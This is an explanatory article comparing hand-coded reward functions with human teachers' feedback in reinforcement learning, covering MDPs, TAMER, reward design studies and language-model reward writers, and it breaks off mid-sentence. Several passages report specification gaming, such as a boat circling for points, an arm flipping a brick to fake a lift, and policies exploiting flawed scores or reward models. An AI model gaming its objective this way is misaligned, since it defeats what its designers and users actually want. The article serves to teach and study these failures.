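# Replacing a Hand-Designed Reward Function with a Human Teacher's Feedback: Advantages and Drawbacks

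## Reward functions, policies and the teacher who replaces the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent" or "learner") works out by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Normally an engineer writes the rule that produces this number before training starts. This rule, called the reward function, or coded reward for short, defines what each action earns in each situation.

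A person can replace the reward function by watching the learner and signalling approval or disapproval. Nobody then has to write the objective as code or build the sensors and software that compute it. But the reward for an action may now depend on more than the current situation and that action, and its average may change during training.

The idea of learning from reward first came from the study of animal learning, which rewards from a watching person resemble. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that animals learn to repeat responses that are closely followed by satisfaction. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a similar machine, in which a pain signal cancelled tentative choices and a pleasure signal made them permanent. The mathematics came instead from optimal control, where the designer already has a measure to maximise. Richard Bellman introduced the Markov decision process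 for such problems in 1957.

### The Markov decision process

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran most of their experiments in a very small world. A simulated robot moves through a grid of 30 cells, with walls between some of them, from a start cell to a goal. Each step lasts about 0.8 seconds and the shortest route takes 19 steps, so a perfect run lasts about 15 seconds. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with five ingredients:

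- $S$, the set of states. The grid has 30, one per cell.
- $A$, the set of actions: up, down, left and right.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition function, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the grid every such probability is 0 or 1, since the robot goes where the move points, or stays put if a wall is in the way.
- $R(s, a)$, the reward function, which gives a number for each state and action.
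- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts.

Knox and Stone describe a very simple coded reward for tasks with a goal. Every move earns −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 0. In the grid, the 19-step route earns a total of −18 and a 25-step route earns −24. The shortest route earns the most reward, so a designer who wants the robot to arrive quickly doesn't have to specify the route.

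The transitions are "Markov", meaning that where the robot goes next depends only on its present cell and move, not on how it reached that cell. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the state as "a sufficient summary of the past".

The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. In general, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy specifies one action per state, so in the grid it can be drawn as one arrow in each cell. With four possible arrows in each of 30 cells, there are $4^{30}$ deterministic policies, about a billion billion. A learner cannot try them all, so most algorithms evaluate individual choices instead.

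### Value, action value and advantage

The grades are forecasts of future reward. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that could happen while the learner follows $\pi$. In plain words: start here, carry on as usual, and add up the reward, counting each later step for less. The action value fixes the first move as well:

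$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This is the forecast if the learner takes action $a$ now and goes back to its usual policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses chess to explain $V$, $Q$ and the advantage. $V$ scores a position under a fixed way of playing, $Q$ scores a position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move gains over the player's usual play.

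An action's advantage depends on the robot's habit, as a cell ten moves from the goal shows. Under the coded reward above with γ = 1, a robot that always moves correctly collects nine rewards of −1 and one of 0, so the cell's value is −9. Driving into a wall wastes a step, which makes that action worth −10 and its advantage −1. The correct move has an advantage of exactly 0 because the robot always makes it. If a clumsier robot drives into the wall half the time in this cell and moves correctly everywhere else, the cell's value drops to −10. The correct move is still worth −9, but its advantage is now +1 because the robot's average from this cell is lower. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that advantages weighted by how often the policy picks each action always average to zero.

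The discount factor changes these numbers a great deal. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner as more far-sighted the closer γ comes to 1, and notes that γ = 1 is allowable in episodic problems, where each attempt ends after finitely many steps. At γ = 0 the learner is myopic, and only the immediate reward counts. Murphy works through a still smaller grid, a single line of cells in which the only reward is +1 for entering the goal:

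- With γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value, and the learner has nothing to go on elsewhere.
- With γ = 1, every move in every cell is worth 1, since the learner can always get there eventually, and again there is nothing to choose between them.
- With γ = 0.9, the move towards the goal is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from one, two and three cells away, and the shortest path wins.

The −1-per-move reward, by contrast, does single out the shortest path at γ = 1, because each extra move lowers the total reward by 1. A reward function and a discount factor therefore make sense only as a pair, and Murphy leaves the choice of both to the designer.

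### One key for praise and one for blame

Knox and Stone replaced the coded reward with feedback from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked these people to teach a green robot frog "to find the water as fast as possible". Pressing the "/" key gave a reward and made the screen flash blue, while pressing "z" gave a punishment and made it flash red. The software counted each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1. The teachers were not told these values, but they were told that rapid presses made a stronger signal and that the robot could handle small delays.

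A signal of this kind is evaluative feedback, which rates what the learner did without suggesting anything better. It becomes human reward when software converts it to a number and gives it to the learner in place of the coded reward. The rest of the MDP can stay the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes this setup as ordinary reinforcement learning in which a person's positive and negative signals replace a hard-coded function, so the user needs neither programming skill nor knowledge of the agent's inner workings.

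The teachers also had to decide what to reward with a press. Some might reward every move they would have made, while others might press only on arrival at the goal. Both are sensible ways to teach, but they produce very different rewards. At one press per approved move, the perfect route earns +19 from the first kind of teacher and +1 from the second, compared with −18 from the code.

A human teacher does not press a key at every step. Knox and Stone's learner therefore used a method called TAMER to continually update a prediction of the teacher's feedback for each state and action, and used that prediction as its $R(s, a)$. A reward model is a predictor that has learned from human judgements and supplies reward when no person is watching.

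### Evaluation compared with other ways of teaching

People can teach a machine in more informative ways than this, though researchers use the terms for them loosely. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts teaching signals by what they convey and when. Feedback concerns past actions, guidance concerns future ones, and a demonstration requires the teacher to carry out the task. If the robot reaches a junction where left leads to the goal and right leads to a dead end, the teacher can tell it to go left before it turns (guidance), approve or disapprove after it turns (feedback), or steer it left (demonstration).

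| Signal | What the person does | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Presses the blame key after the robot has turned right | That turn was bad |
| Corrective feedback | Says, after the turn, that left was correct | That turn was bad, and left was better |
| Instruction | Says "left" before the robot moves | The next action to take |
| Demonstration | Takes the controls and steers to the goal | A whole series of states and actions to copy |

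In Knox and Stone's study, the teachers steered the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys, but only to learn the task. The arrow keys had no effect during training.

Evaluation carries the least information of the four, and Najar and Chetouani acknowledge that the learner still has to find the right action by chance before anyone can praise it. But the signal is easy to build because two values are enough, whereas a correction needs a mapping from the teacher's words or gestures to the robot's actions. Evaluation also requires less skill from the teacher. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the teacher to a sports coach, who can give an athlete useful feedback without being able to perform the skill at the athlete's level.

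In practice, people mix the categories. Najar and Chetouani report that when people can only give evaluations, they also use them to hint at what the learner should do next. The learner then treats a button press that the teacher meant as "yes, go that way" as praise for its previous move.

A teacher can also evaluate by comparison, for example by watching two runs through the grid, one of 19 steps and one of 25, and picking the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fits a reward function to such choices and uses it to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues treat preferences as a separate kind of guidance. So does *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which lists comparative feedback alongside evaluative feedback, demonstrations and corrections. Najar and Chetouani count a ranking of behaviours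 as evaluative feedback, and on the definition above they are right, because the teacher judges what the learner has already done and does not say what would have been better than either run. Unlike a key press, though, a single comparison does not show whether either run was good, since the teacher picks the better one even when both are bad.

A teacher can also judge more than one move at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) ask the teacher to score each episode, or complete attempt at the task, on a scale of several levels when it ends.

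### Markovian and stationary rewards

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. It is stationary if the same state and action have the same average reward throughout training. The −1-per-move rule is both by definition. Randomness alone doesn't violate either condition, because a teacher who misses one press in ten at random still gives the same average reward for the same move throughout the session.

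If a teacher praises the robot only the first time it enters a cell, the reward is not Markovian, because the same move earns +1 or 0 depending on where the robot has been. The reward is not stationary if the teacher praises every correct step in the first minute and hardly any in the fifth.

Coded rewards can fail the Markov condition as well. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes a reward of the form $R(s, a)$, or one that also depends on the next state, but that in general the reward will have to depend on more of the history. His example is the video game Minecraft, where a single frame may not reveal whether the player has sheared a sheep to get wool. One training system used a reward model that takes the last several frames as input. In theory, adding the history to the state always restores the Markov property. For the teacher who praises only first visits, the state would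 have to include which cells have already been visited, and the 30 states of the grid would become as many as 16 billion.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most work makes the simplifying assumption that people's judgements reflect a hidden Markovian reward, so that an episode's value is the sum of separate rewards for its steps. Elahi and colleagues do not need this assumption because their teacher scores the whole episode.

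Zhang and colleagues observe that a stationary reward function gives every policy a definite expected return, and that "the best policy" has a meaning only if these returns are defined. In a finite MDP with discounting, at least one deterministic policy is the best from every state. If the rewards change over time, the best policy may change too, and the usual proofs that learning settles on a good policy no longer apply without modification.

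### What the learner maximises and what the teacher wants

Even a Markovian, stationary reward can be the wrong one. Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, the discounted sum of reward that the algorithm tries to raise, from the task objective, which is whatever the teacher has in mind. The learner has access only to the reward, so it can score very high on the learning objective while its task performance, judged by the teacher's standard, is poor.

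The two objectives agree in the grid with the coded reward, but they may differ when a teacher gives the reward by pressing keys. For example, a teacher might overlook a gap in a wall and believe that the shortest route takes 25 steps. They would then praise every move along that route and punish the robot for heading towards the gap. A robot that follows the 25-step route gets the best feedback it can but takes six more steps than it needs, even though the teacher gave sincere feedback and wanted it to find the water as fast as possible.

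The teacher decides what the task is and when to press, but the designer of the learner picks γ, and so decides how the learner uses the presses. Knox and Stone's central question is which learning objective leads to the best task performance, given the rewards that people really give. They needed a measure of success that did not depend on the key presses, so they counted the steps the robot took to reach the goal.

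## What it costs to write a reward function and to compute it

The −1-per-move reward for the grid takes one line of code, because the task has one aim and the simulator always tracks which cell the robot is in. For most tasks outside a simulator, a designer has to combine several aims into a single number, and the robot needs equipment to measure whatever that number depends on.

### Putting a price on a crash

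*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for a self-driving car should cover: progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and give it a weight, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not all choose the same weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good driving also depends on the region and the weather, and says that researchers still pay too little attention to reward design.

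Badly chosen weights can make a reward function favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose it awards 10 points per kilometre and deducts 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car earns 0, so the learner scores higher by driving and crashing than by staying parked. With a penalty of 100, that trip scores lower than parking. But driving still scores higher for any car that covers more than 10 kilometres per crash, since the break-even distance is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in a million kilometres needs a penalty of ten million points.

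Knox and colleagues ran checks of this kind on real rewards. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between the halfway crash and the parked car, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher total. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest still favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

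One argument for a low crash penalty is that a beginner crashes constantly and, under a realistic penalty, may learn never to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Their answer is persuasive, because a fixed penalty low enough for a beginner remains too low once the car can drive.

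### Hints that become goals

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded the car for how it drove, such as for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Adding rewards to guide a learner towards good behaviour is called reward shaping. It is appealing because the real result, a safe arrival, comes too late to help a learner that is just starting. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

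Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gathered about 60 cases in which a learner met the literal terms of its objective without doing what the designer wanted. In one, from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, cites the boat and a simulated bicycle that rode in circles as reasons for people to recheck the task definition before using a trained system.

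There is a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state a fixed score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the grid, the potential could be minus the number of moves left to the goal. With γ = 1, a move towards the goal earns an extra 1 and a move away loses 1, so stepping back and forth gains nothing. Every route from start to goal earns the same 19 extra points, so the shortest route remains the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) confirms that such a term preserves the optimal policies as long as the potential does not change over time. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or discussed a guarantee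 of this kind.

### A brick turned upside down

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from it, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore paid for the stages on the way as well:

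| What the arm has achieved | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With one version of the 3 cm rule, the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues had reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But code has to measure the height of a particular point on the brick, and they had mistakenly picked one on the bottom face, which rose far enough when the brick was flipped to earn the reward.

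Krakovna and colleagues made this case famous, but they say the reward was based on the height of the bottom face. A commenter on the copy of *Specification gaming* on the web forum LessWrong corrected them, explaining that the arm received a fixed bonus once the face passed 3 cm. This makes the case more worrying, because the rule was sensible except for one wrong reference point.

Other versions of the reward function also failed. With one, the arm learned a grip that held the brick securely but made stacking impossible. With another, it never stacked the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. From the normal starting position, the arm learned the whole task only when the researchers also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the first brick neared the second.

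To rule out the flip, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are easy to write once somebody has seen the arm flip the brick. A teacher who judges the arm by eye doesn't have to foresee the flip and can withhold approval when it happens.

### Write, watch, revise

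Designers usually find and fix such mistakes by training a learner, watching it and changing the reward. Some of the field's best-known systems were developed this way. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how Sony's researchers trained a program to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded the car for progress round the track, but a car behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. For the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers combined many signals from the game, with weights that Dota experts chose at the start and changed "a handful of times". When the researchers based the reward only on winning and losing, training was about ten times slower.

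Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 specialists for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also done so.

Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The experts wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger,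 and 0 otherwise, would have worked.

All but one of the experts wrote something more elaborate, and 53% ended with a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. The reward ranks situations reasonably, since it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, but the learner adds up rewards over time. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 per step indefinitely. If it walks to food in the far corner, it can earn 1 per step there, but it gets thirsty after ten steps on average, and each step of the walk back then subtracts 1.

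Most of the experts (83%) ranked situations in this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate. Booth and colleagues note that Knox had earlier found the same habit in non-experts who taught by giving feedback. A human teacher's feedback may therefore reflect the same misunderstanding, even though nobody has to write a formula.

Trial and error also ties a reward to the learner the designer tested it on. Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the learners fed themselves. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). One reward produced roughly 87,000 to 102,000 well-fed steps over a training run at γ = 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in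 the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. These results all come from a single toy task, though its simplicity should have made the experts' job easier.

### Equipment that measures the result

Even a perfect reward function needs input data. Popov and colleagues worked in a simulator, which supplies the exact position of both bricks. They point out that computing the same reward on a real robot would require extra equipment to locate the bricks.

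*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that other laboratories had installed to compute rewards. One group tracked liquid with thermal cameras to reward a robot for pouring. Others followed objects with motion capture or a separate computer-vision system, and a group that taught robots to open doors used accelerometers to record the state of the door. A new task often requires new equipment, and the robot can't go on learning in places that lack it. The equipment also gives the learner something else to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, mentions a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task.

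A designer can try to compute the reward using only what the robot already measures. Singh and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. They rewarded it for bringing its gripper close to a target position, a distance the robot can compute from its own joints. The gripper moved straight to the target, but the cloth did not end up over the box because the reward contained no information about the cloth.

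Their alternative let a person judge the result. The user first supplied 80 photographs of the finished task. A neural network learned to distinguish these from the images that the robot's camera recorded during training, and its output served as the reward. The network was a reward model, so the robot could exploit its errors by finding scenes that it misclassified as successes. To catch these errors, the program paused every 250 or 500 steps and showed the user the recent image that the network rated most likely to be a success, and the user marked whether it was one.

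During training, the user answered 25 such questions for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for the cloth task and 75 for sliding a book into a shelf. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task, and the robot then succeeded in all ten test trials of each. Without the questions, the same method still succeeded in every trial of the cloth task, but it placed the book in only 60% of trials and never got the mug onto the coaster.

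With a person watching and giving feedback, this set-up did not need motion capture, object tracking or a hand-written test for success. It still needed the camera, because the robot has to see the mug to push it. A human teacher replaces the equipment that computes the reward, but not what the policy needs to choose its actions.

### What code does better than a person

Once the formula and the sensors exist, computing each further reward takes almost no effort. Popov and colleagues needed up to 10 million steps, each with a reward, to teach the full stacking task. A person who judged one step per second, day and night, would need 116 days to judge 10 million. The comparison of 5,196 rewards took about 21 billion steps for each setting of the learner. Singh and colleagues could rely on a few dozen human answers only because a network supplied the reward for the tens of thousands of steps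 in between.

Code also gives the same answer every time. Mathewson notes that an external reward lets researchers compare several learners against a single standard. Booth and colleagues weaken this point somewhat, since a reward tuned on one algorithm favours that algorithm, but every learner still faces the same rule. Tests on the resulting behaviour are consistent in the same way. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote driving rewards and revised them over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers counted how often the resulting behaviour broke seven fixed rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road.

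The greatest advantage of a hand-designed reward function may be that other people can read its code. Knox and colleagues used only the formulas and some arithmetic to show that seven reward functions for driving favoured a crash. No one can examine a teacher's standards in this way before training starts. However, only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

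### Language models that write the reward

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate the cycle of writing a reward function, watching the result and revising it. In Eureka, the best-known such system, the model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, keeps the reward whose policy scores best, and gives the model statistics from the training to help it write an improved version. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Another system, Text2Reward, revises its reward code in response to a person's comments, and matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

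*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a round in which Eureka's language model wrote eight rewards for a task where a simulated arm must press a button. The system trained a policy for a million steps on each reward. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The study also tested 30 design choices, some from published systems and some new, and only four clearly helped. That is a reason for caution about more elaborate designs such as *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search for a reward as a tree. Simple search already works well, and it uses computing time instead of an expert's time.

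Eureka still needs a score that identifies the best policy. A benchmark comes with such a score, and the simulator computes it. For a new task on a real robot, a designer who uses Eureka again has to work out how to measure success. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also object in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that a success rate reveals little about how a robot behaves, so policies often reach the goal in a way that ignores the instructions. Their system replaces the score with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images as well as text. It examines images of the robot's attempts, summarises what went wrong and revises the reward code. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an improved version of this system came second overall across 21 simulated tasks without using the benchmark's score, behind a copy of itself that did use it.

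### Vision-language models that judge the robot

A vision-language model can also supply the reward directly, in place of the human teacher. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on recordings of real robots. The most accurate was a fairly small model that the researchers had trained for this task, ahead of much larger general-purpose models, whose accuracy varied across types of robots and scenes. Policies trained on more accurate rewards performed better, and even small errors in the reward could noticeably affect what the robot learned.

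Some of these errors come from the images themselves. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on table-top tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but much less well on simulated patient care (0.36) and a simulated humanoid (0.26). Some of the disagreement over the humanoid came from flaws in the score. Nine policies earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, which earned about as much.

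In other cases the video was the problem. The model that served as judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and people discovered this only when they inspected the clips. Force is hard to see on video from any angle, for a person as much as for a model. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A robot that learns to touch people therefore needs a force sensor even if a human teacher supplies the reward.

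## How a learner turns feedback into behaviour

When the teacher presses the blame key, the learner receives the number −1 and the time of the press. The robot has often moved on to another action by then, so the learner must estimate which action the teacher was judging. It also needs a rule for turning the number into a change of behaviour, and the right rule depends on what the teacher means by a press.

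### One key press in TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the complete learning algorithm for TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the method that predicted the teachers' feedback in the grid. TAMER divides the credit for a press among recent actions, updates its model of the teacher, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Robot researchers still use it, for example in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025).

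One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was mountain car. A simulated car starts between two hills and has to roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. At each step it accelerates one way, accelerates the other way or coasts. A step lasts about 0.15 seconds, so nobody can judge one step before the next begins.

The designer first chooses a probability distribution for the delay between an action and the press that responds to it. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely and that no others occurred. They took the lower limit from research on human reaction times. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is

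$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is the density of the delay, here 2.5 between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds and 0 elsewhere. The credit is the probability that the teacher was judging that step, so the credits add up to 1.

If the teacher presses the blame key just as a step ends, that step is too recent to get any credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press, and 0.10 seconds of it fall within the range of possible delays, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two steps before that fall entirely within the range and get 0.375 each.

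The learner then compares the press with the prediction of its model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$. For simplicity, suppose the model stores a separate prediction for each state and action. The invented predictions below have a credit-weighted average of 0.20. The press was −1, so the error is −1 − 0.20 = −1.20. The learner changes each prediction by the error times that prediction's credit times a step size of 0.2.

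| Step (seconds before the press) | Credit | Old prediction | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

If the car accelerated left in the earliest of these steps, and the model predicts −0.05 for coasting in the same state, then coasting now has the higher prediction, so the car will coast the next time it is in that state. A TAMER learner explores this way without having to act at random, because blame lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, though they note that it can fail if the teacher doesn't know about an action or can't tell how good it is.

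TAMER assumes that each press refers to a single step, so at least two of the three actions in the example lost value they should have kept. Further teaching should correct most of this, since a bad action keeps occurring shortly before blame while the actions around it vary. The problem is smaller in slower tasks. In Tetris, where an action places a whole piece and takes more than a second, Knox and Stone gave the latest action all the credit. In the grid, where steps last 0.8 seconds, a press 0.3 seconds into a new step would give that step 0.25 of the credit and the previous step 0.75 under the mountain car distribution.

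If the teacher doesn't press a button, the model doesn't change. The teacher may be distracted, or may have left because the learner already performs well. A learner that counted silence as a rating of zero would gradually unlearn what the teacher had praised.

The full mountain car task has too many combinations of position and speed for the learner to make a separate prediction for each. Knox and Stone's model adds up weighted features, each of which responds to a region of similar positions and speeds, so one press by the teacher also changes the predictions for nearby states. Deep TAMER, a later version, uses a neural network. With either model, the predictions only have to rank the actions in each state as the teacher would, even if they don't match the strength of the teacher's feedback.

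A recent system called GUIDE fits a reward model to live feedback so that learning can continue after the teacher leaves. Teachers' standards change during a session, so *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) modifies GUIDE to compare only pairs of ratings given close together in time. It trains the reward model on which rating in each pair was higher.

### Why a discount factor of zero makes this supervised learning

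An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the value of an action under the best policy from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The second term is difficult because it contains the values of later states, which the learner has to estimate, and those estimates keep changing. If the only informative reward comes at the end of an episode, it affects the estimates for early actions only by passing back through every step in between.

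At γ = 0 the second term disappears and $Q(s,a) = R(s,a)$, so the correct answer for a state and action is the feedback the teacher gives it. Fitting a function to examples with known answers is supervised learning, like predicting the price of a house from its size. Unlike a house-price model, however, the learner affects which examples the teacher can label through the actions it chooses.

The teacher has to look ahead for the learner. In mountain car, a good teacher praises the car for rolling away from the goal when it needs momentum. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) gives the example of chess, where a typical coded reward is 0 until the game ends. A person who understands the game can criticise a bad move as soon as the player makes it.

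### Four readings of the same signal

TAMER treats a press as a full judgement of an action, but it could mean other things. Take again the cell ten moves from the goal, with the same coded reward and γ = 1. If teachers could send exact numbers, each of the following would be a reasonable thing to send:

| Reading | Correct move | Move into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 |
| Action value, with correct moves afterwards | −9 | −10 |
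| Policy label | right | wrong |
| Advantage, if the robot hits the wall half the time here | +1 | −1 |
| Advantage, if the robot always moves correctly | 0 | −1 |

**Reward.** Both moves use up one step, so they earn equal rewards. The learner tells them apart by adding up the rewards that follow, moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ after each step. This assumes that the teacher rates only what the step itself contributed and leaves the learner to account for later rewards. Early systems worked this way, including an agent that learned to cook in a simulated kitchen and Cobot, which learned from the users of a text-based online world. Knox and Stone found that designers nevertheless gave future rewards less weight than usual. The kitchen agent had γ = 0.75 and Cobot 0.7, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 with a coded reward. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds,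 so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

A learner can treat feedback as the value of an action. It predicts the teacher's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, as TAMER does. This approach assumes that the teacher has already considered each action's consequences. According to Najar and Chetouani, Dorigo and Colombetti took it in 1994 by setting the discount factor γ to zero, but without a model of the teacher.

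Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, say that TAMER treats feedback as a reward function, whereas Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, say that it in effect learns the action values of the best policy. The two descriptions agree when the discount factor γ is 0, because a model of the reward is then also a model of the action value. They differ when γ is 1. For example, a teacher might send −9 for the correct move, −8 for the next and so on up to −1, where each number already accounts for all the remaining steps. A learner that treats these numbers as rewards adds them up to −45 and so counts the same future steps repeatedly.

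**Policy label.** Here the learner makes actions marked "right" more likely, without estimating how much better they are. Chisari and colleagues used such labels to train a robot arm that chooses a movement 20 times a second from camera images. Each movement starts with the label $q = 1$. When the arm goes wrong in a way that is hard to correct, the teacher presses a button that sets $q$ to 0 for every following movement, until another press sets it back to 1. The learner then reduces the loss

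$$L(s,a) = -q \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

which raises the probability of movements labelled 1 and ignores those labelled 0. This spares the teacher from rating every movement, but the label has to be right over the whole stretch between presses. The robot also learned from ten initial demonstrations and from the teacher's corrections, so its success doesn't depend on labels alone. Another method, Advise, counts how often the teacher has called an action right or wrong and allows for mistakes.

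**Advantage.** The learner assumes that the teacher compares the action with what it usually does. COACH, an algorithm built on this assumption, doesn't need a model of the teacher. It applies each piece of feedback $f$ directly to the policy's parameters $w$:

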